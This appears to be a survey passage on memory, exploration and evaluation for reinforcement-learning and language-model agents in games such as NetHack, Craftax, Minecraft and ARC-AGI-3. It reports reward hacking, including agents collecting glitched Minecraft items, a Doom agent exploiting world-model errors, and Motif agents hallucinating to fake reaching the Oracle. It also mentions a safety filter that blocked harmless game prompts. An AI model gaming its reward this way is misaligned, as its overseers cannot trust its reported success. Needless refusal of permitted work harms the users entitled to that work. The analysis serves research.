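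On simulated robot tasks that need only a few steps of memory, LSTMs usually learned from less data than transformers. Later work also suggests that transformers are useful on a narrower range of tasks than they first appeared to be. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of memory network on ten small video games. In the easy version of Battleship, with earlier hits and misses hidden, the transformer averaged 0.13 and a network without memory averaged 0.20. The LRU, a recent recurrent network that updates its memory by a linear rule, averaged 0.67.

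Forgetting can't be the main reason for the transformer's low score, because it averaged only 0.20 even with all the earlier hits and misses on screen. The network without memory averaged 0.70. Wang and colleagues note that their transformer, unlike a recurrent network, cannot carry an episode's history from one round of training to the next. They also warn that other settings could change the ranking. Ni and colleagues' result still shows that a transformer can learn to use a fact from 1,500 steps ago, in a simple task and with a context window long enough to contain that fact.

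### Checking that memory would help

Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with partial information sometimes outscore memoryless agents that see everything. They proposed a test for choosing environments. An experimenter trains a memoryless agent twice, once with the ordinary observations and once with more information about the state, keeping other settings as similar as possible. If the extra information clearly raises the score, the environment is "memory-improvable", and a memory agent that closes part of the gap is probably recovering the missing information.

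In one version of Battleship, the agent ordinarily observes only whether its last shot hit. An agent with "perfect memory" sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, and an agent with the full state also sees the ships. Perfect memory is the fair target for comparison, because remembering past shots can't reveal a ship that the agent hasn't found yet.

Training settings can also affect the gap. Tao and colleagues varied network width in a robot walking task and the number of copies of a maze run in parallel. Both changes affected the scores, even though the maze agents trained for the same total number of steps. The researchers therefore recommend fixing such settings for each environment before comparing algorithms.

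Tao and colleagues' benchmark, POBAX, has 11 environments that passed the test, ranging from a ten-cell T-maze to a version of the survival game Crafter with the agent's inventory hidden. They trained two recurrent agents and a transformer, with 30 runs per environment. All three scored higher than the memoryless agent with ordinary observations and lower than the agent with more information, as we would expect if they were using memory to recover part of the hidden state. Tao and colleagues left out a third maze because finding its rare reward was too hard for all three algorithms, so their results don't show how memory and exploration interact when both are difficult.

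The test compares memoryless agents with each other, so it doesn't measure the side effects of adding memory. Memory adds parameters and can make a network easier or harder to train. To measure these effects, an experimenter has to give the memory agent a task where it doesn't need its memory.

### Twin environments

Every game in POPGym Arcade, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has two versions with the same rules, one that shows everything that matters and one that hides part of it. The ten games each come in three difficulty levels and two image sizes, making 120 environments across both versions. All the games use the same five actions and image format, so one network can play any of them.

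In Navigator, for example, the agent has to reach a treasure without touching any explosives. The visible twin always shows both, while the hidden twin shows them on the first step and only the agent after that. In Skittles, the agent dodges falling blocks, and in the hidden twin each block has a 50% chance of appearing in any given frame. Each block takes 11 steps to fall, so the agent has a 1 − 0.5¹¹, or 99.95%, chance of seeing it at least once. In principle, an agent with perfect memory could always work out from the hidden twin what the visible twin would show. People who played the hidden twins averaged 0.33 out of 1.

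Wang and colleagues define two differences in score:

- The Observability Gap is the memory agent's score on the visible twin minus its score on the hidden twin.
- The Memory Bias is the memory agent's score on the visible twin minus the score of a memoryless agent on that same twin.

It follows that

$$\text{hidden score} = \text{memoryless agent's visible score} + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}$$

Two networks can therefore reach nearly the same score in different ways. A Gated Delta Network and a MinGRU, both recent recurrent designs, averaged 0.469 and 0.471 on the hidden twins, but the Gated Delta Network's Gap was smaller by 0.090 and its Bias was worse by 0.091. It reconstructed hidden information better, but lost about as much because it was harder to train or had some other disadvantage unrelated to hidden information.

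The Gap is misleading without the Bias. On medium Navigator, the transformer scored −0.45 with the treasure hidden and −0.49 with it visible. The Gap was slightly negative, which would normally mean that hiding the treasure did no harm, but the transformer had not learned to play either version. The memoryless network scored 0.86 on the visible twin, so the transformer's Bias was −1.35. Similarly, the Gap in Tetris was close to zero because every memory network scored about −0.99 on both twins.

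The twins are also not perfectly matched. On hard Battleship, the LRU scored 0.60 with the earlier shots hidden and 0.47 with them visible. Extra information can't lower the best possible score, so something about the fuller images, or about training on them, must have made learning harder.

The Bias, averaged over all games, was negative for every memory network, so adding memory hurt performance when the agent didn't need it. Wang and colleagues also varied network size on Battleship and Minesweeper. Adding memory layers beyond a certain depth tended to worsen the Bias, while enlarging the memory state tended to reduce the Gap.

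### Old observations that should not matter

To study how agents use their memory, Wang and colleagues measured how much each past image affects the agent's current estimate of future reward. Let Q(a) be the network's estimate for action a at step n, and oₜ the image it saw at step t. The gradient of Q(a) with respect to oₜ measures how much the estimate would change if the pixels of that image changed slightly. Dividing by the total for all images gives each image's share:

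$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q(a) \rVert_1}$$

In a visible twin, the current image contains everything relevant to future reward, so its share should be 1 and every earlier image's should be 0. Wang and colleagues found instead that images from the first two-thirds of the episode had a significant influence in every game and with every memory network. They call this "value smearing". It occurred even though each network had a direct connection that let the policy bypass memory. They found similar patterns with PPO and DQN, and in a network trained to predict only the immediate reward.

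They then tested whether old observations could change what the agent does. They added noise to one early image in recorded episodes and recalculated the agent's preferences. For the LRU, a single corrupted image could change the preferred action 50 or even 100 steps later. The image-processing part of the network might have caused this by reacting badly to noise, so they also shuffled the first few images of an episode without altering them. The agents' preferences still changed considerably.

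An ideal reasoner takes the same action after any two histories that lead to the same belief state. These agents can act differently after two such histories, so an observer who knows the true state, the goal and the best move may still predict the wrong action. The correct explanation of a move may also include an irrelevant image from 50 steps earlier.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary play. A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which may not resemble the differences between real episodes, and agents don't normally see shuffled histories. Wang and colleagues suspect that smearing contributes to the drawbacks of memory but say they have not proved it. They did not test language models or agents that learn a model of their environment.

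### Whether small tasks tell us about large ones

The agent in the T-maze only has to remember the single bit of information on the sign, whereas a NetHack player meets thousands of facts and can't know in advance which will matter. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their memory length ignores how much information the agent has to store and how noisy its observations are. Most of the transformers' advantage disappeared between their maze and Visual Match, which is still a small grid world. An agent might also pass separate tests of memory, exploration and credit assignment but fail when it needs all three at once, for instance because it never explores far enough to learn what is worth remembering.

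This objection seems right about forecasting. A good result in a small task shows that an agent can learn something under favourable conditions, which is a poor basis for predicting its score in a large game. But replacing the small task with the large game would not tell us why the agent succeeds or fails there. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that Minecraft and even lightweight versions of it, such as Craftax, demand so much computing power and such complex agents that it is difficult to isolate a research question.

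Tang and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent gathers mushrooms that grow back. The experimenter can enlarge the world and widen the agent's view from a small patch to the whole world. When rewards kept changing, agents with memory adapted better than agents without it, but still did worse than simple search programs.

Small tasks also let an experimenter calculate what a perfect agent would score, which nobody can do for NetHack. In the POBAX version of the T-maze, the best possible return is 4γⁿ⁺¹ for a corridor of n cells, or about 3.58 for ten cells with γ = 0.99. For Battleship, Tao and colleagues could calculate the average score of a player who chooses shots using the probabilities of where the ships might be, a policy they describe as optimal. Without such a reference, a score is hard to interpret. For example, turning the right way 80% of the time is a perfect result if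 the sign is right only 80% of the time.

Even measuring how much memory a task needs quickly becomes impractical as the task gets longer. Ni and colleagues show that the worst-case number of operations grows as (O + A)ᵀ, where O is the number of possible observations, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. For the twelve-step T-maze, with four observations and four actions, their formula gives about 13 trillion operations. We can work out the answer for that maze by reasoning about it, but neither reasoning nor computation is likely to work for a game with thousands of steps.

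Known answers also let researchers check the tools they use on larger agents. Wang and colleagues could call the influence of old images a mistake in the visible twins because the correct influence there is zero. They saw similar patterns in the hidden twins, but an agent there needs some of its old observations, so they could not determine how much of the influence was mistaken. A researcher who applies the same measure to an agent in NetHack faces that problem in every episode.

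## Large game worlds and agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers training RL agents in large game worlds have mostly used Montezuma's Revenge, NetHack, Minecraft, and smaller games that borrow from the last two. In some of these games, reward was so rare that early agents learned almost nothing, so researchers added other sources of guidance, which affect the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

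### The games

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game from 1984 in which the player explores an underground temple room by room, collecting keys and treasure. The screen shows the whole current room but none of the others. To reach the first key, the player has to use ladders and a rope and jump over a rolling skull. The player usually loses a life after one wrong move, and the original DQN agent never scored a point in the game.

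NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text symbols. As *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) describes it, the player descends through more than 50 levels, retrieves a special object and escapes through five difficult final levels. Players call this "ascending", and often take years to do it for the first time. Death ends the game for good. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) introduced NLE, software that connects the game to RL agents. Each action is a single keystroke, so throwing a dagger takes three: one to throw, one to choose the dagger and one for the direction.

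MiniHack uses NetHack's monsters, objects and terrain to build small tasks. A researcher describes a level in a short text file, and the software generates it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) divides the tasks into navigation, skills such as using an item, and tasks from other benchmarks.

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to eat, drink and sleep. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrites Crafter to run about 250 times faster, then extends it with ideas from NetHack. The extended game has nine floors, 43 actions and 65 achievements. The effect of each potion colour changes every episode, so the agent has to test the potions and remember the results.

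Minecraft is a practically endless three-dimensional world of blocks with no fixed goal. Researchers often ask agents to obtain a diamond, which requires wood, then a crafting table, then better and better pickaxes. This task takes a person about 10 minutes, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning.

| Game | What the agent can't see | Length | When reward comes | New world each episode |
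|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Other rooms | Thousands of steps | On rare events, such as taking a key | No |
| NetHack | Unexplored areas and other levels | Often hundreds of thousands of steps for a win | Often, if reward is the game score; at most once in tasks such as finding a character | Yes |
| MiniHack | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Usually on completing the task | Usually |
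| Crafter | The world outside a small view | Up to 10,000 steps | On the first completion of each achievement | Yes |
| Craftax | Also other floors and the effects of potions | Tens of thousands of steps for a successful run | As in Crafter, and when health changes | Yes |
| Minecraft | Everything outside the field of view | About 10 minutes of human play for a diamond | Depends on the experimenter | Usually |

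Whether reward is sparse depends on how the reward is defined as much as on the game. An agent rewarded for its NetHack score gets points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper, while an agent rewarded only for finding one particular character in the same dungeon may never receive any reward. The size of each reward also affects what agents learn. Matthews and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 for every achievement in Craftax, and their agents learned to stay out of the dungeons, where they usually died quickly. The researchers then raised the reward for harder achievements to as much as 8.

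### Worlds that change every episode

All of these games except Montezuma's Revenge normally use procedural generation, in which a program builds a new map from random numbers for each episode. A fixed list of button presses can work almost every time in Montezuma's Revenge, but in NetHack the keystrokes that led to the stairs in one game will walk the character into a wall in the next. A high average score over many dungeons is therefore evidence that the agent has a policy that responds to what it observes.

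Procedural generation can also make exploration easier. *The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that the stairs sometimes appear close to where the agent starts. The agent can then succeed by luck and use what it learns in harder dungeons. The paper's agents learned to reach the stairs in 50% to 80% of episodes, depending on the character they played. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first key is always the same distance from the start, so an agent gets no easy episodes to learn from.

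### Bonuses for novelty

One response to sparse reward is an intrinsic reward, which the training program computes and adds to the reward from the game. The simplest kind depends on how often the agent has visited each state. If N is the number of visits, the bonus might be 1/√N, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent earns more by reaching new states, so it explores even if the game has given it no reward.

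Novelty bonuses reward an agent for reaching new states, but an agent that receives only observations has trouble counting states. In Bakker's corridor, every cell looks alike, so the bonus gives no reason to walk past the first cell. In NetHack, hardly any two screens are identical, so almost every screen counts as new. A novelty bonus also can't help with the dark combination lock, where a wrong press looks the same as a correct one.

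Random network distillation, or RND, replaces the count with a prediction error. It uses a network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network g to reproduce f's output on the observations the agent has seen. The bonus for an observation o is

$$r_{\text{int}}(o) = \lVert g(o) - f(o) \rVert^2$$

The error is small for familiar observations, because g has been trained on them or on similar ones, and large for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues, who introduced RND in 2018, reported that it averaged about 8,200 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than an average human player.

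RND has had mixed results in games with changing worlds. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, it helped agents on some tasks and made them consistently worse on at least one. Matthews and colleagues tested it on Craftax along with two other bonuses, ICM and E3B. ICM rewards an agent for reaching situations that a learned model predicts badly, and E3B rewards it for moving away from what it has already seen in the current episode. After a billion steps, which would take a person over six years of continuous play, none of the three had improved on plain PPO, and E3B had clearly lowered the reward agents earned. Matthews and colleagues suspect that Craftax's own rewards are frequent enough to learn from, so the bonus mostly distracts the agent.

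The bonus still changed what the agents did. Agents with E3B were the best at growing and eating a plant, perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter. The agent with the highest total reward, PPO with a recurrent network, ignored plants completely. It also got worse at defeating zombies as training went on, because it spent more time underground and zombies live on the surface. Someone who looked only at the zombie results would wrongly conclude that the agent was forgetting how to fight.

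### Returning first, then exploring

A novelty bonus shrinks as an area becomes familiar. If the agent leaves an area half explored, it may earn little bonus for going back, and its policy may no longer be able to get there. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues developed for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, deals with this by keeping an archive of places and the routes to them.

The algorithm groups similar screens into cells, for example by shrinking each image to a few pixels. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has rarely picked, and returns there without exploring on the way. It can do this by restoring a saved state of the game or by using a policy trained to reach chosen cells. From there it explores, often with random actions, and adds any new cells to the archive. If it finds a better route to a cell already in the archive, it replaces the stored route. When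 the algorithm works from saved states, a second phase trains a network to follow the best routes reliably despite small random disturbances.

This is the same strategy that quickly opens the combination lock with a light. The first version of Go-Explore, in 2019, averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Matthews and colleagues consider the game solved and no longer useful for research on exploration, because the method depends on a world that is always the same and mostly deterministic. A route through one NetHack dungeon is useless in the next. Go-Explore's success is also weak evidence of what the final agent understands, since random search can find a route through a room without any knowledge of what a key is for.

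### Learning from human play

In Video PreTraining, or VPT (2022), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used recordings of people to train an agent to play Minecraft. Online videos show what players see but not which keys they press, so the researchers first paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action this way is easier than choosing one. For example, if an inventory screen has just opened, the player must have pressed the inventory key.

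The model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with predicted actions, and a second network learned to imitate the players. The researchers then trained this network by RL, with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It crafted the pickaxe in about 2.5% of 10-minute episodes. An agent that has first learned to imitate humans already chops trees and makes tools, so it reaches rewards that random keystrokes would almost never produce.

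But an agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL) can also come across mistakes in its reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft glitch that lets a player make an item appear without crafting it, by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item can't be used, but VPT's reward function counted it. When the researchers applied RL directly to the network that had imitated all the videos, the agent collected the reward for crafting tables it didn't have and never learned to make even a wooden pickaxe. This did not happen with a network that had trained further on the first few minutes of play, where people make real tables and tools. The researchers suspect that this network's habits were strong enough to keep it away from the glitch until it had learned how much more reward it could get with real tools.

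### Training inside a learned model

DreamerV3 (Hafner and colleagues, 2023) learns a world model instead of imitating human players. The model compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and the agent's action. The program trains the policy on sequences that the model generates. The agent then plays the game with the improved policy, and the program uses the new experience to correct the model. The model can learn from every observation, so even steps without reward help. The program can also train on a rare success many times.

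DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. In the 2023 version of the paper, 24 of 40 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Like VPT, DreamerV3 earned rewards for items along the way, but the two results are not directly comparable because DreamerV3 had simpler controls and blocks that broke faster, which shortened the task.

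World models have since done well in the smaller games. Dedieu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, reached about 67% of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic, the fast copy of Crafter, after a million steps. Human players reached 65%. Matthews and colleagues had reached 90% with PPO, but after a billion steps. In the full version of Craftax, their agents made no progress on the harder achievements, and ten times more training barely helped.

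A policy trained inside a model can learn to exploit the model's errors. Dharna and colleagues retell an example from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained an agent in a learned model of the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing, or put out fireballs as they formed. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game, so anyone who watched the agent only there would see strange movements with no purpose and miss the explanation, which is the model's errors.

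### When the substitute becomes the goal

An agent that gets a bonus for unfamiliar images can earn it indefinitely in a maze by standing in front of a television that shows random images. This is known as the noisy TV problem. The same problem arose when Whidden (2024), quoted by Dharna and colleagues, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red with a bonus for screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent quickly left the first house and then stayed in a part of town where moving water, flowers and people kept combining into new images. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

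*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tried a substitute reward based on the meaning of the game's messages. NetHack shows a message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of screens. The researchers gave a language model, Llama 2, pairs of messages from recorded games and asked which was the better sign of progress. They then trained a reward function r to match its answers, modelling the probability that Llama 2 prefers message 1 as e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two messages.

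During play, the agent earns r divided by N³ for any message above a threshold, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in that episode. A second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first. Without this division, agents got stuck in loops, trying to interact with objects that the available actions could not affect.

Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score. A NetHack character starts with a pet, and the agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games, because the kill earns points and a living pet kills monsters that the agent could have killed. Agents trained with Motif's reward killed it in about 33% of games, though this varied a lot between runs.

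Klissarov and colleagues then combined their reward with the very sparse one from NLE's Oracle task, which gives the agent 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agents in *The NetHack Learning Environment* had reached the Oracle only once, by luck. Motif's agents succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but the researchers watched them play and found that they almost never left the first level.

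The agents survived, often for thousands of turns, until they met a yellow mold, which they killed and ate. Eating it makes a character hallucinate, and the game then displays monsters as other creatures. The agents then stayed near a monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the Oracle. NLE checked only what was on the screen, so it counted this as a success.

Dharna and colleagues describe the same discovery in 2026 but report a success rate of 40%, compared with about 30% in the *Motif* paper. The two accounts otherwise largely agree, and both connect the discovery to the abilities that the agents gained from the intrinsic reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick. Several of the messages that Motif rewarded most offer the agent a corpse to eat, which may also have helped.

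We cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it falsely believed it had found the Oracle. The reward depended on the displayed symbol, so an agent that knew it was hallucinating would have had good reason to act the same way.

Nobody could have predicted this behaviour from the task either. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's instructions with nearly the same meaning, the new agents went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. In another test, which counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still succeeded, but less often. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) acknowledged the loophole but kept the original Oracle task, so its success rates on that task still have to be checked against the games themselves.

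### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

NetHack's score is also a substitute for the game's aim, which is to ascend. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition open to any kind of program. Entries could use all 113 keyboard actions and had to play every type of character. The organisers ranked them by number of ascensions, then by median score. No entry ascended, so median score decided the result.

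Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural category. RAPH combined a trained network for fighting with hand-written rules for eating, exploring and managing items. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a gap of more than four times between symbolic and neural agents, perhaps because it counts only fully neural entries. The neural entries still reached nearly five times the median score of the 2020 baseline.

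AutoAscend's programmers built in much of what an RL agent would have to discover. The program keeps a record of every level it has visited, so it doesn't have to learn what to remember. It also divides play into strategies that can interrupt one another. It switches from exploring to fighting when a monster appears, and from fighting to emergency healing when the character is badly hurt. If AutoAscend suddenly stops exploring, a researcher can find the reason in its code. Piterbarg and colleagues later modified it to record which strategy was active at each moment, an explanation that a trained network doesn't provide.

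None of the programs was close to winning. *LuckyMera* (2023) notes that an earlier bot, BotHack, had won an older version of NetHack, but mostly through an exploit that the game no longer allows.

### Why the score misleads

Hambro and colleagues found that a winning game scores at least 12,200 points, while people averaged 6.98 million across 20,000 winning games. Some experts try to win with as few points as possible. AutoAscend scored over 30,000, more than twice the minimum for a win, in one of every 20 games it played as a Valkyrie, a strong character. It never came close to winning.

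The competition's scoring also rewarded caution. Because the scoring used the median, teams concentrated on their weaker characters. Some kept the agent on the first levels, away from dangerous monsters, although it could easily starve there. Others had the agent quit once it had enough points. The best neural entry quit in 46% of its games. Dharna and colleagues say that agents learned to "camp" on early levels, but Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction as an intentional strategy by the teams. A log of the agent's moves could look the same in both cases, so to explain the behaviour we would need to know whether training produced it or a programmer wrote it in.

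### NetHack since the Challenge

Piterbarg and colleagues trained neural agents on AutoAscend's recorded games. Their best agents beat the median score of earlier fully neural agents by 127% when they learned from recordings alone, and by 25% when they could also play the game during training. Larger networks and more data were not enough to match AutoAscend.

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster, and used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train two small language models to choose among them. For the same number of training updates, models with skills improved their dungeon depth 7.2 times as much as models that chose single keystrokes, and models that could use both improved 8.6 times as much.

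The skills shorten the horizon because one decision can cover many keystrokes, which makes it easier to connect a choice with its result. They also let the agent play more of the game in each round of training, and they contain human knowledge of NetHack. The comparison doesn't separate these effects. Cupiał and colleagues report that even GPT-5, the strongest model they tested with the skills, remains far from solving the game, though they tested it without further training.

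## Language-model agents in dungeon, text and puzzle games

A language model that has never played NetHack has probably been trained on a lot of text about it. Before its first move, it can explain that stairs lead down and that rotten food is dangerous, which an agent trained from scratch could learn only by playing. This knowledge makes rare rewards less of an obstacle. But a language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to play, and the harness also determines how much of the game's history the model receives.

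### What the harness does

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple harness whose first prompt explains the rules of the game and lists the available actions. On each turn, the harness adds the latest observation in words, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead", and the model replies with an action such as "north". If the reply isn't a valid action, the harness notifies the model and carries out a default action, such as doing nothing.

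The model's weights do not change during play, so anything the agent learns about the current game has to be in text that it can see or look up. In Paglieri and colleagues' harness, the context window (the text a model can take in at once) holds the last 16 observations and the actions that went with them, and this history is the agent's entire internal state. In Bakker's maze, the sign would still be in the history when the agent reached the junction if the corridor had ten cells, but with 20 cells it would be gone and even a perfect reasoner would have to guess.

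Other harnesses provide more memory. Some use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long history with a summary. Some let the model write notes to files, search those files or run programs. An agent with files can in principle remember anything, but it has to decide what to write down and when to look it up. The harness's design affects what the agent does, so a score measures the model and the harness together. Paglieri and colleagues define an agent as a model combined with a prompting strategy.

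Google's Gemini models scored 0% on one game because Google's software flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the models couldn't plan.

### Six games and a new measure of progress

BALROG tests models on six games without any training on them:

| Game | What the agent does | Typical number of turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions in a grid world, such as fetching a key | 10 | All or nothing |
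| TextWorld | Explores a house and uses objects by typing commands | 100 | Share of sub-tasks completed |
| Baba Is AI | Pushes blocks with words on them, which changes the rules of the puzzle | 100 | All or nothing |
| MiniHack | Solves small NetHack tasks, such as mazes and fights in corridors | 100 | All or nothing |
| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and survives | 1,000 | Share of milestones reached |
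| NetHack | Descends through the dungeon | 10,000 to 100,000 | Progression |

According to *BALROG*, a note on the benchmark's methods by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, each task is run 5 to 25 times.

BALROG uses a progression score instead of NetHack's own points, which can mislead, as the 2021 NetHack Challenge showed. According to the benchmark's documentation page *NetHack Learning Environment*, the researchers used records of human games to calculate, for each dungeon level, the share of players reaching it who went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which measures the character's strength. An agent's progression is the higher of the two percentages for the furthest dungeon level and the highest experience level it reached. The start of the game counts as 0% and a win as 100%.

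The progression score measures how far an agent got, and is a poor guide to how it would have done from there. A score of 20% does not mean that the agent has a one-in-five chance of winning. People who get deep into the dungeon usually arrive with good equipment and a strong character, but an agent that runs down the stairs with neither and dies on arrival gets the same credit.

In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average over the six games, at 32.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 32.3%. No model solved any of MiniHack's quests or box-pushing puzzles. In NetHack, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average progression, at 1.57%, and most of the other models scored at or near zero. Adding a picture of the game to the text lowered GPT-4o's overall average to 22.6% but raised Claude's to 35.5%, so the format of the observations also affected the ranking.

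Newer models do far better. In August 2026, the company Quesma (2026) found that models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could solve all eight opening levels of the commercial puzzle game Baba Is You at the first attempt. BALROG uses its own version of the game, so the results are not directly comparable. In NetHack, the best episode on BALROG's leaderboard as of September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's, at 20.61%. That is the best of five episodes, whereas o1-preview's 1.57% was an average, so comparing the two exaggerates the improvement.

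### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Paglieri and colleagues noticed that models often left the dungeon by the stairs on the first level, which ends the game at once. When the researchers asked about this in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that leaving ends the game. The models also correctly identified rotten food as potentially deadly, but often died from eating it. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap".

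The gap makes it harder to predict an agent's behaviour from what it says it knows, and harder to explain that behaviour. The questionnaire rules out the explanation an observer would naturally give for the agent walking out of the dungeon, that it doesn't know the rule. The agent may instead have failed to recognise these stairs as the exit, or it may have recognised them but never connected them with the rule.

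Some of the difficulty comes from making the model choose every keystroke. Cupiał and colleagues had GPT-5 play 32 games with the 78 ready-made skills described in the previous section and 32 with single keystrokes. The model had the same knowledge of NetHack in both conditions. With skills, it averaged 4.64% progression and reached dungeon level 5.7 on average. With keystrokes, it averaged 1.78% progression and level 1.5, and used about seven times as much text per game.

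### A searchable record of every move

A full record of a NetHack game is too long for a model to reread on every turn, so harnesses usually keep summaries or rely on the model's notes. Both can omit a detail that matters a thousand moves later.

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harness that writes every observation, action and result to a text file, which the model searches with ordinary programming tools. They added this log to coding agents, harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex that let a model read files and run programs, and compared them with the same agents without it. Without the log, the agents still received the current observation on every turn, had some earlier ones in their context window, and could write notes.

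In NetHack, each agent played "lifetimes" of five episodes, and the log carried over from one episode to the next. Over ten lifetimes, GPT-5.6 reached an average best progression of 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it, over 15 lifetimes each. The log helped only a little in the first episode, when there was no earlier game to look up.

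An agent's best score tends to rise over five attempts even if the agent learns nothing. If each episode independently has a 10% chance of going well, at least one of five will go well 41% of the time. Both agents had five attempts, so this effect alone can't explain the difference between them, although taking the best score would favour whichever agent was more erratic.

A more serious problem is that all five episodes start from the same random seed, and the prompt includes this fact. The agent can therefore use the log of an earlier episode as a map, at least for the parts of the dungeon that are the same each time. Go-Explore did something similar in Montezuma's Revenge, where the world never changes. An agent could improve a lot this way over five episodes without getting any better at NetHack. A sixth episode in a new dungeon, with the old log still available, would help show how much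 of the improvement carries over to other dungeons.

Fox and colleagues' best first episode, with GPT-5.6, reached 25.66%. This is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 20.61%, but the two models were tested under different conditions, so GPT-5.6 isn't necessarily the better player. Fox and colleagues could pick from ten first episodes, while the leaderboard had five. Their agent could also run programs, and its prompt contained reminders about food, prayer and dangerous monsters. The prompt also told it never to take the stairs up from the first level, a mistake that Paglieri and colleagues' models kept making. The best episode in any lifetime reached 40.8%.

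### Games that do not explain themselves

NetHack's rules are public, so a model can know them in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

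In one game, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. To finish a level, the player has to plan several paths so that the ghosts hold switches open at the right moments. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Rewards are rare in later levels, where the developers required random play to fail for a million steps.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so players can't rely on what they have read. The Foundation had ten people try each game and kept it only if at least two finished every level. The common claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

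The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. Let *h* be the number of actions in a human baseline, roughly the median of the people who finished the level, and *a* the number the agent takes. The score for level *l*, and the score for a game with *n* levels, are

$$S_l = \min\left(\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\;1.15\right), \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

An unfinished level scores zero. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished. In a five-level game, an agent that finishes only the first three gets at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, however few actions it uses. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

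When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of four leading models, at 0.50%. The squaring makes this score hard to interpret. Suppose every game has five levels. An agent would score 0.50% if it finished only the first level of one in every 13 games, at human speed, or if it finished only the first level of every game, with 3.7 times as many actions as people need. The score therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that rarely works out what a game is about from one that always does so slowly.

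Only actions in the game count toward an agent's score, not its reasoning or any programs the harness lets it run. An agent that writes its own simulation of a game can therefore try thousands of moves there without affecting its score.

### One model, two scores

By September 2026, scores were far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% score and describes the benchmark as saturated.

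The harnesses differ in what the agent keeps between turns. The Standard harness is the same for models from every company, and with it the agent keeps only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

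ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
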